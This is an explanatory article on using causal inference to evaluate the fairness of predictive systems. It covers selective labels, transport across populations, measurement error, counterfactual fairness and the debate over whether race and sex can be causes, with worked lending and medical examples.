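# Causal inference in fairness evaluation: generalisation, missing data and measurement

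## What fairness evaluations measure and the causal tools used to examine them

A fairness evaluation compares a predictive system's decisions, errors or scores across groups of people to support a claim about fairness. The evaluator usually runs the system on past cases with recorded outcomes, splits the results by a protected attribute such as race, sex or age, and compares the groups. The arithmetic is easy, but it is much harder to know whether the past cases can support a claim about anyone else. Most of the tools for that come from causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with how data came about and what would happen under a different course of action.

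A hypothetical lender has a model that predicts from an application form whether the applicant will repay, and it plans to let the model make future lending decisions. It first runs the model on five years of loans that its officers approved and compares the error rates for two racial groups. If the rates match, the lender would like to conclude that the model will treat creditworthy applicants from both groups equally well.

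Three gaps lie between the result and that conclusion, and another million loans of the same kind would not narrow any of them. First, future applicants may be younger than the borrowers on file, may apply through a website instead of a branch, and will borrow in a different economy. Second, the people whom the officers turned down have no repayment outcome because they never received a loan. Outcomes that exist only for people who got a certain decision are called selective labels. Third, "repaid" may not mean "creditworthy", because a careful borrower can default after the lender's own billing mistake and a reckless one can repay with a relative's money.

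### The metrics

Write $A$ for the protected attribute, $X$ for the features on the form, $Y$ for the outcome (1 if the borrower repays) and $\hat Y$ for the model's decision (1 if it would approve). Many models first produce a score $\hat p$, an estimated probability of repayment, and approve above some cutoff. The lender's file holds 1,000 past borrowers from each of two racial groups:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
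|---|---|---|
| Repaid, model approves | 720 | 540 |
| Repaid, model refuses | 80 | 60 |
| Defaulted, model approves | 80 | 160 |
| Defaulted, model refuses | 120 | 240 |

Four fairness metrics come up again and again, and each follows from these counts.

- Demographic parity holds when the rate of positive decisions, $P(\hat Y=1\mid A=a)$, is the same in every group. The model approves 800 of 1,000 in group 1 and 700 of 1,000 in group 2, so it fails.
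- Equalized odds holds when the groups have the same true positive rate, $P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=1,A=a)$, and the same false positive rate, $P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=0,A=a)$. The true positive rates are 720/800 and 540/600, both 90%. The false positive rates are 80/200 and 160/400, both 40%. The model passes.
- Predictive parity holds when the positive predictive value, $P(Y=1\mid \hat Y=1,A=a)$, is the same. Of the borrowers the model approves, 90% repaid in group 1 (720/800) and 77% in group 2 (540/700). It fails.
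- Sufficiency holds when a given score means the same outcome probability in every group: $P(Y=1\mid \hat p=p,A=a)$ does not depend on $a$. If the only "score" is approve or refuse, this amounts to predictive parity plus the same condition among the refused, where 40% of group 1 repaid (80/200) and 20% of group 2 (60/300). It fails here too.

The mixed verdict arises because the groups repaid at different rates, 80% in group 1 and 60% in group 2. With true positive rate $t$, false positive rate $f$ and a share $\pi$ who repay, the positive predictive value is $t\pi/(t\pi+f(1-\pi))$, which rises with $\pi$ whenever $t$ and $f$ are above zero. If two groups have the same nonzero $t$ and $f$ but different $\pi$, their positive predictive values therefore differ, which violates predictive parity. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) note in *Causal Fairness Analysis* that the literature contains many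 fairness measures, that some are mutually incompatible, and that choosing among them is hard even for the system's designers.

A better model would not remove the conflict between sufficiency and equal error rates. The Bayes-optimal predictor, which returns the true outcome probability given its inputs, satisfies sufficiency if group membership is among those inputs, but its error rates will usually still differ between groups with different distributions of risk. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) argues that equal performance across subgroups is an unreliable measure of fairness even on representative data, if those data reflect real disparities. It also warns that when selection has made the data unrepresentative, comparing subgroups may be invalid unless the evaluator makes explicit assumptions about how the selection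 worked.

All of these metrics are properties of a joint distribution of decision, outcome and group, and the trouble is which distribution. The lender wants

$$P^*(\hat Y=1\mid Y=1,A=a),$$

where $P^*$ refers to future applicants and $Y$ now means creditworthiness. The file gives

$$P(\hat Y=1\mid W=1,S=1,A=a),$$

where $P$ refers to past applicants, $S=1$ marks the ones whom the officers approved, and $W$ is the ledger entry. (Strictly, then, "repaid" in the table is $W$.) To get from the lower expression to the upper one the lender has to assume something about why people applied, why officers approved them and how the entries got into the ledger. Those are assumptions about causes.

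### Causal graphs

A causal graph is a diagram with variables as nodes and an arrow wherever one variable directly influences another. The missing arrows matter most, because each is a claim that one variable has no direct influence on another. Graphs with just three variables contain most of the logic.

Income affects both a borrower's interest rate and their chance of default, so it is a common cause of the two (rate ← income → default). Borrowers on high rates will therefore default more often even if the rate itself doesn't make default more likely. Comparing only borrowers with the same income, which statisticians call "conditioning on" income, removes this part of the association.

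If a poor credit history leads to a higher interest rate, and the higher rate leads to default, then the rate is a mediator (history → rate → default). History and default are associated because history influences default through the rate, and conditioning on the rate blocks that path.

A collider is a variable where two arrows meet, such as approval in income → approval ← guarantor. Suppose half of all applicants have a high income, half have a guarantor, and the two are unrelated. Officers approve anyone with at least one of them. Among approved borrowers, everyone with a low income has a guarantor, compared with half of those with a high income. Conditioning on approval creates an association between two variables that do not influence each other. A file of past loans contains only approved borrowers, so any analysis of it conditions on approval. *A structural approach to selection bias*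 (2004) argued that the selection biases known to epidemiologists share essentially this structure. In each, the analyst conditions on a common effect of two variables, where one is the exposure or a cause of the exposure, and the other is the outcome or a cause of the outcome.

For larger graphs the rule is d-separation. As Bareinboim and Pearl (2016), in *Causal inference and the data-fusion problem*, define it, a set of variables $Z$ blocks a path in either of two ways:

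- the path contains a node in $Z$ from which one of its arrows departs (a common cause or a mediator), or
- the path contains a collider, and neither the collider nor any of its descendants is in $Z$.

A path here is any chain of edges, regardless of which way the arrows point. If $Z$ blocks every path between $X$ and $Y$, then $X$ and $Y$ are independent given $Z$, whatever the equations behind the arrows. A collider's descendants matter because they carry information about it. For example, keeping only applicants who got a welcome letter is nearly the same as keeping only approved applicants.

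The path X ← W1 ← Z1 → Z3 ← Z2 → W2 → Y in their example shows the risk of adjusting for variables just because they are available. The path is closed without adjustment because Z3 is a collider. Adjusting for Z3 opens it, and adjusting for W1 as well closes it again.

### Potential outcomes and identification

The other common notation starts from individuals. $Y(1)$ is the outcome a person would have under some treatment, and $Y(0)$ is the outcome they would have without it. The treatment's effect on that person is the difference between the two, but no one can observe both. In the lending example, the treatment is receiving the loan, so $Y(1)$ is whether the applicant would repay if approved. The lender's file records this only for approved applicants. $Y(0)$ is not useful here because it would describe repayment of a loan that was never made.

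*Methods in causal inference. Part 3* (Bulbulia, 2024) lists three assumptions under which researchers can estimate average potential outcomes from ordinary records. Consistency means that a person's recorded outcome equals their potential outcome under the treatment they received. Exchangeability, or ignorability, means that treatment is unrelated to the potential outcomes among people with the same measured covariates. For example, among loan applicants with identical forms, those approved and those refused must be equally likely to repay if given a loan. This fails if an officer acts on something he noticed in the interview but did not write down. Positivity means that people of every type have some chance of receiving each treatment, so a branch that never lends to applicants below a certain income violates it.

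A target quantity is identifiable if such assumptions, together with unlimited data of the available kind, would be enough to determine it. For Bareinboim and Pearl, this means that any two models that satisfy the graph and produce the same observed distribution also give the same value for the quantity. Finding two such models that give different values is enough to show that the quantity is not identifiable.

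Suppose the lender's officers also refused 400 applicants from group 2, and the model would refuse all 400 too. If none of them would have repaid, the model's true positive rate among all past applicants in the group is 540/600, or 90%. If all of them would have repaid, it is 540/1,000, or 54%. The lender's file is identical in both cases, so only an assumption about the refused applicants can narrow the range.

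For the effects of actions there is a standard positive result. Write $P(y\mid do(x))$ for the distribution of $Y$ if somebody set $X$ to $x$, as in an experiment. A back-door path is one that ends with an arrow pointing into $X$. If a set $Z$ contains no consequence of $X$ and blocks every back-door path from $X$ to $Y$, then

$$P(y\mid do(x))=\sum_z P(y\mid x,z)\,P(z).$$

In the interest-rate example, $Z$ is income, so we estimate how default varies with the rate within each income level, then average over incomes. The back-door condition implies ignorability given $Z$, which connects the two notations. When adjustment fails, other methods may still identify the effect, and the three rules of the do-calculus cover all of them for queries of this kind. If no sequence of these rules removes the $do$, the effect is not identifiable from observational data under the graph.

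### Why the three gaps belong together

The missing outcomes could push the true positive rate in group 2 from 90% down to 54%. Measurement error and a change in the population can also alter this rate. Suppose the ledger lists 100 group 2 borrowers as defaulters although they paid in full, late, after a billing error. If the model would refuse all 100, counting them as creditworthy lowers the rate to 540/700, or 77%. Or suppose that 80% of the group's good payers are salaried and 20% self-employed, and that the model approves 95% of the salaried and 70% of the self-employed, for an average of 90%. If future good payers are split evenly between the two, the rate will be 82.5%. In all three cases, the calculation depends on values that are not in the file, which the lender has filled in from the recorded values without noticing.

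Edwards, Cole and Westreich (2015), in *All your data are always missing*, call such steps hidden imputations (to impute a value is to fill it in) and follow them through a made-up study of 600 people with HIV, half of whom inject drugs. The question is how injecting changes the count of CD4 immune cells a year after treatment begins. Since the authors built the data, they know the true effect, and they add one defect at a time:

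| Defects so far | Estimated effect (cells/mm³) |
|---|---|
| None | −120 |
| An unmeasured variable influences both drug use and CD4 count | −77 |
| Half of one subgroup of drug users also drops out | −98 |
| One patient in five also has the wrong drug use on record | −57 |

The dropouts happened to bring the estimate closer to the truth, so an evaluator cannot assume that removing one bias improves the answer. An analyst who reports −57 as the effect has treated each patient's reported drug use as their actual drug use. The analyst has also filled in the dropouts' outcomes with the average for their reported group, and each patient's outcome under the other exposure with the other group's average. Edwards and colleagues recover −120 with the same kind of imputation once they have the correct exposures and the previously unmeasured variable. Howe, Cain and Hogan also argued in 2015 that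 confounding, selection bias and measurement error are all missing-data problems.

The analogy runs in both directions. Ding and Li, in *Causal Inference*, regard causal inference as inherently a missing-data problem, because at most one potential outcome per person is ever observed. Nabi, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2022), in *Causal and Counterfactual Views of Missing Data Models*, take the converse view and make "on record or not" the treatment. Let $R=1$ if a value is on record, and let $L^{(1)}$ be the value that would be there if somebody had set $R$ to 1. Then

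$$p(l^{(1)})=\frac{p(l,R=1)}{p(R=1\mid l^{(1)})}.$$

An analyst who can work out the probability of being on record, given the underlying values, can rebuild the complete distribution by weighting each record by the inverse of that probability. If officers approve one in four applicants of some type, each one on record counts four times. The difficulty is working out the probability, since it may depend on values that nobody has.

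The two problems differ slightly. Nabi and colleagues point out that a binary treatment has two potential outcomes and a missing value has only one, which allows identification results for missing data that have no counterpart for causal effects. The refused applicants are a missing-data problem, since the only outcome of interest is whether they would have repaid if given a loan.

### Nodes for selection, missingness and measurement

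Graphical methods deal with the same gaps by adding nodes to the causal diagram. Bareinboim and Pearl do this for data fusion, their term for combining datasets from different populations, sampling schemes and experimental conditions. A node $S$ represents entry into the data. If entry depends only on the treatment $X$, and nothing confounds $X$ and the outcome $Y$, then $P(y\mid do(x))=P(y\mid x,S=1)$, so the effect can be estimated correctly from the biased sample. If entry also depends on the outcome, as when people who earn more after a training programme are more willing to report their earnings, no method can recover the effect without stronger assumptions.

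For a change of population they draw a square node pointing at each variable whose mechanism or background factors differ between the source and target populations, and call the result a selection diagram. Where only the age distribution differs, an effect measured in the source population carries over by a transport formula:

$$P^*(y\mid do(x))=\sum_z P(y\mid do(x),z)\,P^*(z).$$

The calculation combines the effect at each age $z$ in the source with the age distribution in the target. The same calculation gave the 82.5% above, with an error rate in place of the effect and type of work in place of age.

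Reweighting of this kind is not always right, and an analyst cannot tell when it is wrong from the two distributions alone. In *Generalizing Experimental Findings*, Pearl describes two cities that differ in average reading ability. An analyst applying a treatment effect from one city to the other must adjust for this difference if it comes from age, which probably changes how people respond, but not if it comes from school programmes that do not themselves alter the response. The reading scores could be the same in both cases. Bareinboim and Pearl therefore accept that nobody can justify transferring an effect without knowing where the populations differ and where they agree.

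*Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (Mohan and Pearl, 2019) treats missing values similarly. It gives every incomplete variable a recorded copy and a switch that determines whether the copy shows the true value or a blank. (The switch is coded the opposite way from $R$ above.) In the paper's example, a school surveys its pupils, and some do not give their weight. If teenagers of a certain age refuse out of rebelliousness, the arrow into the switch comes from age. The school has everyone's age, so the joint distribution of age, sex and obesity is recoverable, meaning that some procedure computes it consistently from the incomplete data. If obese pupils withhold their weight out of embarrassment, the arrow comes from obesity itself, and in that graph no procedure recovers the joint distribution, however many pupils the school surveys.

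Mohan and Pearl add that the reason for missingness "is a causal, not a statistical concept", even when the quantity wanted is a plain regression coefficient. Estimating a true positive rate can therefore require a causal graph, because the process that included some people in the data and excluded others is causal even though the rate itself is not.

Measurement error is the one gap that the data-fusion framework leaves aside, an omission stated in a footnote. *On Measurement Bias in Causal Inference* (Pearl, 2012) had already represented it by adding a node to the graph for the noisy record $W$, with an arrow from the true variable. If the error rates are known and do not depend on anything else in the graph, an analyst can correct the distribution without correcting individual records. Suppose the ledger lists 40% of borrowers as in default, including every true defaulter but also 10%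 of good payers. The true share is $(0.40-0.10)/(1-0.10)$, or one third. The correction makes the estimate less precise, and it is wrong if the assumed error rates are wrong. It is impossible when the record carries no information about the true value.

Bareinboim and Pearl state that potential outcomes and causal graphs are logically equivalent, so any valid inference in one is valid in the other. With potential outcomes, it is easy to see how much is missing, because one can lay out the rows and columns, mark the blanks, and ask what each was filled with. It is much harder to judge from a list of covariates whether ignorability holds, since that is a statement about outcomes nobody observed. A graph breaks this judgement into smaller ones about what influences what, and also shows which extra variable would be worth measuring. Pearl thinks that judging ignorability without a graph is close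 to hopeless in all but simple cases. He is not neutral on this question, but the reading-scores example supports his view.

*Causal inference with observational data* explains confounding, selection bias and measurement bias as the result of a back-door path that the analyst opened or failed to close. Bulbulia argues, however, that ordinary causal graphs are used to detect confounding and do not fully show measurement and population biases that arise without confounding. To show these biases, he uses single-world intervention graphs, which include potential outcomes in the diagram. He also finds that restricting the population produces a bias formally equivalent to certain kinds of measurement error, which is another reason to treat the lender's gaps together.

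### Whether the attribute caused the decision

Much of the literature on "causal fairness" uses these tools for a different purpose. *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research* (2026) describes the aim as finding out whether and how a protected variable causes unjust outcomes, for instance by asking how a person would have performed had they belonged to another group. Plečko and Bareinboim use the stock example of graduate admission at Berkeley in the 1970s, which showed a 14% difference in admission rates in favour of men. Gender might have influenced the decisions directly, and it might also have influenced them indirectly, by affecting which department people applied to. Most people would condemn the direct influence but might accept the indirect one. Plečko and Bareinboim show that statistical fairness measures alone cannot separate the two, even with unlimited data. *Causal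 Humility* (2026) adds that a difference between groups may reflect discrimination, earlier disadvantage, measurement error, unequal opportunity, legitimate qualification or a mixture of these.

The Berkeley question would remain even if the records covered every applicant and contained no mistakes. The lender's question, by contrast, is about its records. It can ask whether its file supports the figure of 90% without taking a view on whether race caused any refusals. Race still belongs in the lender's graph, with an arrow into approval if the officers treated the groups differently, but there it helps explain who ended up in the file. Whether race or sex can be a cause at all is disputed, and the dispute matters much more for the Berkeley question than for the lender's.

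## Stating the question: population, outcome, groups and decision policy

The lender's true positive rate of 90% has a definite meaning only once the lender specifies whose applications it covers (the population), what counts as creditworthy (the outcome), how people are sorted into groups, and what happens to applicants after the decision (the decision policy). These four choices define the target quantity, which is the number the evaluation should establish. Two evaluators with the same data can reach opposite verdicts if they make one of these choices differently.

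### The four choices

To define the population, the lender has to name the people on whom it will use the model, but that may not be enough. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, treat it as the bare minimum. They ask whether a company with an automated hiring system should compute its fairness metrics on its own applicants or on everyone who applies for similar jobs. These pools can differ because people avoid firms that they expect to reject them. Suppose 1,000 qualified men and 1,000 qualified women are looking for work in a trade, and a firm with a reputation for turning women away gets applications from 500 of the men and 50 of the women. If it hires 20% of each group, or 100 men and 10 women, demographic parity holds among its applicants, but it has hired 10% of all the qualified men looking for work and only 1% of the qualified women.

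The applicant figures are the right ones for a claim about the hiring model alone, but they can't show that the firm gives women in the trade an equal chance, because the firm's past behaviour shaped the applicant pool. Fawkes and colleagues don't think any general rule can determine the right population. They want evaluators to say which one they chose, how it may differ from the people in the data, and why it suits the task.

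The outcome needs a definition specific enough to apply to a single case. "Creditworthy" might mean paying every instalment on time, or repaying in full by the end of the term. Under the second definition, a borrower who misses some due dates but repays the whole loan by the end of the term is creditworthy. The lender should choose a definition before looking at what its ledger contains, so that the choice isn't determined by which data happen to be available.

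An evaluator who compares races and sexes separately can miss a problem that affects only some combinations of the two. If a model approves 50 of 100 Black women, 90 of 100 Black men, 90 of 100 white women and 50 of 100 white men, both races and both sexes have an approval rate of 70%. It also matters whose view of group membership the evaluator uses. An evaluator would want the race that loan officers perceived when testing whether the officers discriminate, but the race with which people identify is usually the better choice when testing whether the model serves a community well.

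The decision policy is easy to overlook, but a claim about outcomes has to say which treatment it assumes, because illness and repayment depend partly on how people are treated in the meantime. Suppose there are two groups of 100 patients, and each patient has a 60% risk of stroke without treatment. Treatment halves the risk, and doctors treat 80 patients in group 1 but only 20 in group 2.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
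|---|---|---|
| Patients treated | 80 | 20 |
| Events among the treated (30% risk) | 24 | 6 |
| Events among the untreated (60% risk) | 12 | 48 |
| Events on record | 36 | 54 |
| Events if doctors had treated nobody | 60 | 60 |

The two groups had the same need for treatment, but group 2's need appears 50% higher in the record. In the notation of potential outcomes, the untreated risk $P(Y(0)=1\mid A=a)$ is 60% in both groups, while the recorded risk $P(Y=1\mid A=a)$ is 36% in group 1 and 54% in group 2. A hospital should use the recorded risk to predict how many beds it will fill under its current practice, and the untreated risk to decide whom to treat. It can only estimate the untreated risk with further assumptions about how doctors chose which patients to treat.

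The same confusion can make a faultless model look unfair. Suppose a model flags exactly the 60 patients in each group who would have an event without treatment, and suppose treatment prevents half of these events and causes none. Of the flagged patients, 24 in group 1 and 6 in group 2 stay well because of treatment. The positive predictive value on the recorded outcomes is therefore 60% (36/60) in group 1 and 90% (54/60) in group 2. An evaluator who overlooked the treatment policy would report a large violation of predictive parity and blame the model.

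Fawkes and colleagues give an example from lending. A bank approves loans with a new model but still sets interest rates with an old one, and the rate affects whether borrowers can repay. If the old model sets higher rates for one group, its members will default more often, and the bank may then cite those defaults as a reason to refuse that group credit. Fawkes and colleagues found policies that could affect outcomes in this way in 85% of the benchmark fairness datasets they examined.

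### Equal performance or a different decision

Even with all four choices made, a "fair" system can mean either one that performs equally well across groups or one that would have made the same decision about each person had they belonged to another group.

A model's decisions can be unaffected by a person's group while its error rates still differ between groups. Suppose a lender approves anyone who has lived at the same address for three years, and sex has no influence on how often people move. No woman would have got a different decision as a man, but the error rates will be unequal if a stable address predicts repayment well for men and badly for women. Conversely, a lender might equalize its error rates by giving each group its own cutoff, but then some applicants would have got a different decision in the other group.

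American courts have often asked about the individual decision. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) cites *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), a death penalty case in which the Supreme Court did not accept a racial disparity as sufficient evidence of discrimination and wanted evidence that race had played a part. But the law does not reduce neatly to one causal quantity. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) points out that the federal employment statute also forbids decisions in which race or sex was one motivating factor among several.

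### Counterfactual fairness and path-specific effects

Matt Kusner and colleagues turned the question about the individual into a formal definition in 2017. A predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every record $x$ and all groups $a$ and $a'$,

$$P(\hat Y(a)=y\mid X=x,A=a)=P(\hat Y(a')=y\mid X=x,A=a).$$

Both sides concern the same person, who belongs to group $a$ and has record $x$. The left side is the prediction they get, and the right side is the prediction they would have got as a member of $a'$. Since the attribute may have influenced the record, the record has to change along with the group.

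An analyst needs a structural causal model to work out the changed record. In such a model, each variable is a function of its direct causes and a noise term for everything else. Kusner and colleagues' main example is law school admission, where $X$ includes college grade point average (GPA). Suppose, with made-up numbers, that GPA equals $3.0+0.2A+U$, where $A$ is 1 for the advantaged group and $U$ is the noise. An applicant with $A=0$ and a GPA of 3.5 has $U=0.5$. Keeping her $U$ and switching $A$ to 1 gives a GPA of 3.7. A school that admits only applicants with a GPA above 3.6 would reject her and accept her counterpart, so its rule is not counterfactually fair. A rule based only on $U$ would treat the two alike.

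This definition counts every effect of the attribute as unfair, but path-specific methods let the analyst permit some of them. In the Berkeley admissions case, where women applied more often to competitive departments, the usual analysis permits the path through department but not the direct one. To separate the two paths, the analyst considers $Y(D(a),a')$, the decision if the applicant chose a department as they would in group $a$ but the committee treated them as a member of $a'$. The mathematics does not determine which paths are acceptable. Someone who thinks schools had steered girls away from the less competitive subjects might reject the department path too.

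### When a group metric can stand in for it

Nobody observes the counterfactual record, so counterfactual fairness is hard to check directly. Anthis and Veitch show that in some circumstances a group metric does the job. They single out the part of the features that the attribute does not influence, because a counterfactually fair predictor can depend only on that part. The causal graph then determines which metric such a predictor satisfies. Three kinds of defect in the data lead to three different metrics:

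- **Measurement error leads to demographic parity.** Suppose race affects whether a crime is reported and prosecuted but not whether anyone commits it. The only path between race and the unaffected features runs through the recorded label, which is a collider and blocks it. The predictions are therefore independent of race.
- **Selection on the label leads to equalized odds.** Suppose sicker patients and richer patients are both more likely to have lab tests, and the data cover only people with tests. This restriction opens a path between wealth and the unaffected features, and the path runs through the disease. Among people with the same disease status the path is closed, so the predictions are independent of wealth given the outcome.
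- **Selection on predictors leads to calibration**, which in their definition is sufficiency applied to the predictor's output. Suppose a bank has data only on people who chose it, and their choice depended on their finances and their group. Any association between group and repayment then runs through the finances, so the predictor's output accounts for it.

They tested this on the Adult dataset, which contains census records and a label for income. They gave each person a simulated protected attribute, altered a feature so that the attribute influenced it, and introduced one defect at a time. Their fair predictor makes two predictions for each person, one for each value of the attribute, and averages them in proportion to the size of the groups. To two decimal places, the gaps between groups came out as follows:

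| Gap between groups in | Data with measurement error | Data selected on the label | Data selected on predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Equalized odds | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Calibration | −0.82 | 0.22 | 0.00 |

In each column only the predicted metric is close to zero. An evaluator who applied demographic parity to the selected data would have judged a predictor unfair even though it is fair by construction. In the measurement error case, the fair predictor was less accurate than an ordinary one on the data with the error (77% against 83%) but more accurate on data without it (82% against 80%). Some of the apparent loss of accuracy came from no longer reproducing mistakes in the labels.

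The result depends on strong conditions. The graph must be correct, and the attribute must share no common cause with the features or outcome. The association between attribute and outcome must also be "purely spurious", meaning that the rest of the record doesn't help predict the outcome once we know the attribute and the unaffected features. Lending will often violate this last condition. If discrimination at work lowers a group's income, and low income makes people default, then the attribute influences income, and income still helps predict repayment.

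The last condition is faithfulness, which requires that no two causal effects cancel exactly. Without it, a predictor could favour half of the women, penalise the other half equally, and still show perfect demographic parity. Exact cancellation is unlikely to happen by chance, but a developer who trains a model to equalise a metric may cause it. Passing the right metric is therefore weaker evidence of counterfactual fairness when the developer optimised for that metric.

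Real datasets also tend to have more than one defect. If the lender's officers based approvals partly on applicants' finances and partly on their race, and the billing department made more mistakes with one group's accounts, the graph contains both selection on predictors and measurement error. Counterfactual fairness is then not equivalent to any of the three metrics, by Anthis and Veitch's general theorem.

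### What selection does to the counterfactuals

All of this assumes that the causal model gets the counterfactual records right. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, argue that the usual models cannot do this. Almost all the models they found in the literature assume that the attribute has no causes in the graph and that the noise terms are independent. Together these assumptions imply ignorability, $X(a)\perp A$. In the law school data, this means that if the men who applied had been born female, their records would on average look just like those of the women who applied.

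Ignorability holds when an experimenter assigns a treatment by coin toss, but there is little reason to expect it to hold for law school applicants. Most men at college in the 1950s would probably not have gone had they been born female, so they would have had no GPA to compare. Similarly, if a disability halved the time a person could study, a student who managed to apply to law school anyway would probably be exceptional, and without the disability would have had an outstanding record. Under the standard model, she would have had only the record of an average applicant without the disability, so a predictor that is "fair" by this standard does not account for what she had to overcome.

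The paper attributes the problem to selection. Even if sex at birth were as good as random in the whole population, entry into the dataset ($S=1$) would still depend on both sex and things like grades, so it is a collider. Looking only at people in the data creates an association between sex and the potential records, unless the influences on entry happen to balance exactly.

In some datasets one can show that ignorability fails. If it held within the data, then for a woman with record $x$,

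$$P(S=1\mid x,\text{woman})=P(S(\text{man})=1\mid x,\text{woman})\times\frac{P(S=1\mid \text{woman})}{P(S=1\mid \text{man})}.$$

The first factor on the right is the chance that she would have entered the data had she been a man, and it cannot exceed 1. Her actual chance of entry can therefore be no higher than the ratio of women's to men's entry rates, which is about 0.48 for the Adult dataset. But that dataset includes everyone in the census who worked at all and earned more than $100 a year, so a woman who meets these conditions is certain to enter. So no model with independent noise can have the right counterfactuals for these data. Even if her chance of entry were within the limit, ignorability could still fail.

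Fawkes and colleagues prove that a predictor that is counterfactually fair according to a wrong model satisfies demographic parity on the selected data, and they argue that it guarantees nothing more. This fits the results of Anthis and Veitch, whose fair predictor violated demographic parity in both selected datasets. Selection also undermines estimates of path-specific effects, because the standard results for identifying them require independent noise. Two well-known papers had estimated such effects on the Adult dataset. In his doctoral thesis, *Data Quality in Causal Machine Learning with Applications to Algorithmic Fairness*, Fawkes (2025) concludes that selection bias is almost always present in applications of fair machine learning and that it prevents most causal effects from being identified from observational data alone.

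The argument from selection applies to sex but not to race. A child's race is correlated at birth with the family's wealth, education and neighbourhood, so even a census would not resemble a randomised trial. It is also unclear whether a counterfactual about race should change these circumstances or hold them fixed.

### Can race or sex be a cause?

An old objection is that it makes no sense to speak of the effect of something nobody could manipulate. The statisticians Donald Rubin and Paul Holland coined the slogan "no causation without manipulation". Pearl and others reply that an intervention can be well defined even if nobody can carry it out. They seem right on this point, since we can ask what the tides would do without the moon.

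The more serious objection is about what race and sex are. Issa Kohler-Hausmann argued in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (2019) that treating race as a clearly defined treatment on otherwise identical people means reducing it to the signs by which we recognise it, such as skin colour. If race is instead a social position, made up of institutions, expectations and unequal opportunities, then imagining "the same person but of another race" leaves out most of what race is.

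Hu and Kohler-Hausmann connect this to modularity, the assumption that each arrow in a causal graph stands for a separate mechanism that could be changed without changing the others. Without modularity, the distinction between direct and indirect effects loses its meaning. They compare sex with being Catholic. A graph might have arrows from "Catholic" to "attends Sunday Mass" and "believes in the resurrection", but these practices and beliefs are part of what Catholicism is. If all Catholics gave up Mass for a Saturday service at a synagogue, we couldn't assume that "Catholic" kept its old meaning and its other effects.

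They make the same argument about Berkeley. The graph has an arrow from sex to choice of department, which treats sex as separate from the association of mathematics with men. In their view that association is part of what sex means socially, so an analyst who removes it is no longer studying the effect of sex as we know it. They accept that a Catholic can reject the Pope's authority and a woman can apply to study mathematics, because their argument is about the categories rather than each individual in them. How strong it is depends on which features make up a category and which only result from belonging to it. Eye colour is plainly not part of being Catholic, but people will disagree about other cases, such as whether neighbourhood is part of race.

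Lily Hu gives the practical version in Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. II* (2019). Jamal is a Black student with a GPA of 3.7 at Pomona High School, where most students are Black. To test whether an employer treated him fairly, we need his white counterpart, Greg. There are at least three candidates:

- Greg attends Pomona and has a 3.7, like Jamal.
- Greg attends Pomona and has a 3.9, after an adjustment for the gap between Black and white students at that school.
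- Greg attends the mostly white high school nearby and has a 3.82, after an adjustment for the national gap.

If the employer calls back everyone above 3.8, Jamal's treatment is fair if we compare him with the first Greg and unfair if we compare him with either of the other two. All the gaps are equally real, so more data about grades would not tell us which Greg to use. Hu concludes that people first decide which outcomes are unjust and then draw the graph to match. That may be overstated, since a graph can reveal consequences that its author did not foresee, but she is right that the choice of counterpart is partly moral. Bob, a hypothetical Black defendant in Anthis and Veitch, presents the same ambiguity. A white Bob might be born to white parents, or his parents might themselves have been born to white parents. Anthis and Veitch do not choose between the two.

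### Replies to the objection

One reply is to manipulate perceived race instead of race itself. In 2004 the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported sending employers fictitious résumés, each randomly assigned a name typical of white Americans, such as Emily or Greg, or of Black Americans, such as Lakisha or Jamal. Résumés with white-sounding names received about 50% more callbacks. *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race* notes that the experimenters changed only the information about race, not anyone's race. Tests that swap the names in a chatbot's prompt use the same design.

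Because the names were randomly assigned, we can conclude that they caused the difference in callbacks, whatever race may be. It is harder to say what the employers were responding to. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, cite research in which Black-sounding names also prompted beliefs about social class and criminal records. They argue that perceiving someone's race changes how one reads the rest of the file. Suppose a prosecutor compares a Black and a white defendant, both arrested in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn. The prosecutor may find the location unremarkable for the Black defendant and surprising for the white one, so matching the files on location can make them differ in what the location suggests to the prosecutor.

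The paper argues that researchers should say what they think a perception of race contains and which facts ought to earn equal treatment. It does not conclude that such tests are useless. Rose (2022) takes a more statistical approach, modelling discrimination as acting on perceived identity. The model implies that researchers should measure how far a signal such as a name shifts the race that people perceive. This would help in comparing experiments, since a small gap in callbacks might mean either that there was little discrimination or that few employers associated the names with any race.

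Traag and Waltman (2024), in *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness*, treat race and sex as causes and build a moral judgement into their definition of bias. They call a direct causal effect a bias if it is unjustified, and any causal effect a disparity if its path includes a bias. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, an employer required a high school diploma that the work did not call for, and race affected people's chances of getting one. By these definitions, the hiring had a diploma bias and a racial disparity, but no racial bias. Traag and Waltman state that the data cannot show whether an effect is justified.

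This makes it easier to see where two people disagree, but it does not answer Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection, because it assumes that a causal arrow can run from race to other variables. Traag and Waltman admit that they have no definitive answer to questions such as whether a man's clothes should change when we imagine him as a woman, but they do not see this as a reason to abandon research on bias. Whether an effect is direct also depends on which variables are in the graph, so adding one between race and the decision can reclassify a bias as a disparity even though nothing in the world has changed.

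The most cautious reply is to draw no arrow out of the attribute. The evaluator then links race to income, address and similar variables by associations, without claiming how these arose, and uses arrows only for effects such as that of income on default or of an officer's decision on who appears in the file. The evaluator can still define a true positive rate for each group and study how missing outcomes distort it. Any arrow into approval can start from the race that the officers perceived.

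Hu would go further and judge many outcomes directly. In her view, whether the existing gap in health is unjust does not depend on the health Black Americans would have had in some counterfactual world. The lender can state, using only associations, the claim that its model recognises creditworthy applicants equally well in both groups. Claiming that no Black applicant would have got a different answer had they been white requires more than associations, and a lender making that claim has to say which white applicant it means.

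## Checking whether the recorded outcome is the one that matters

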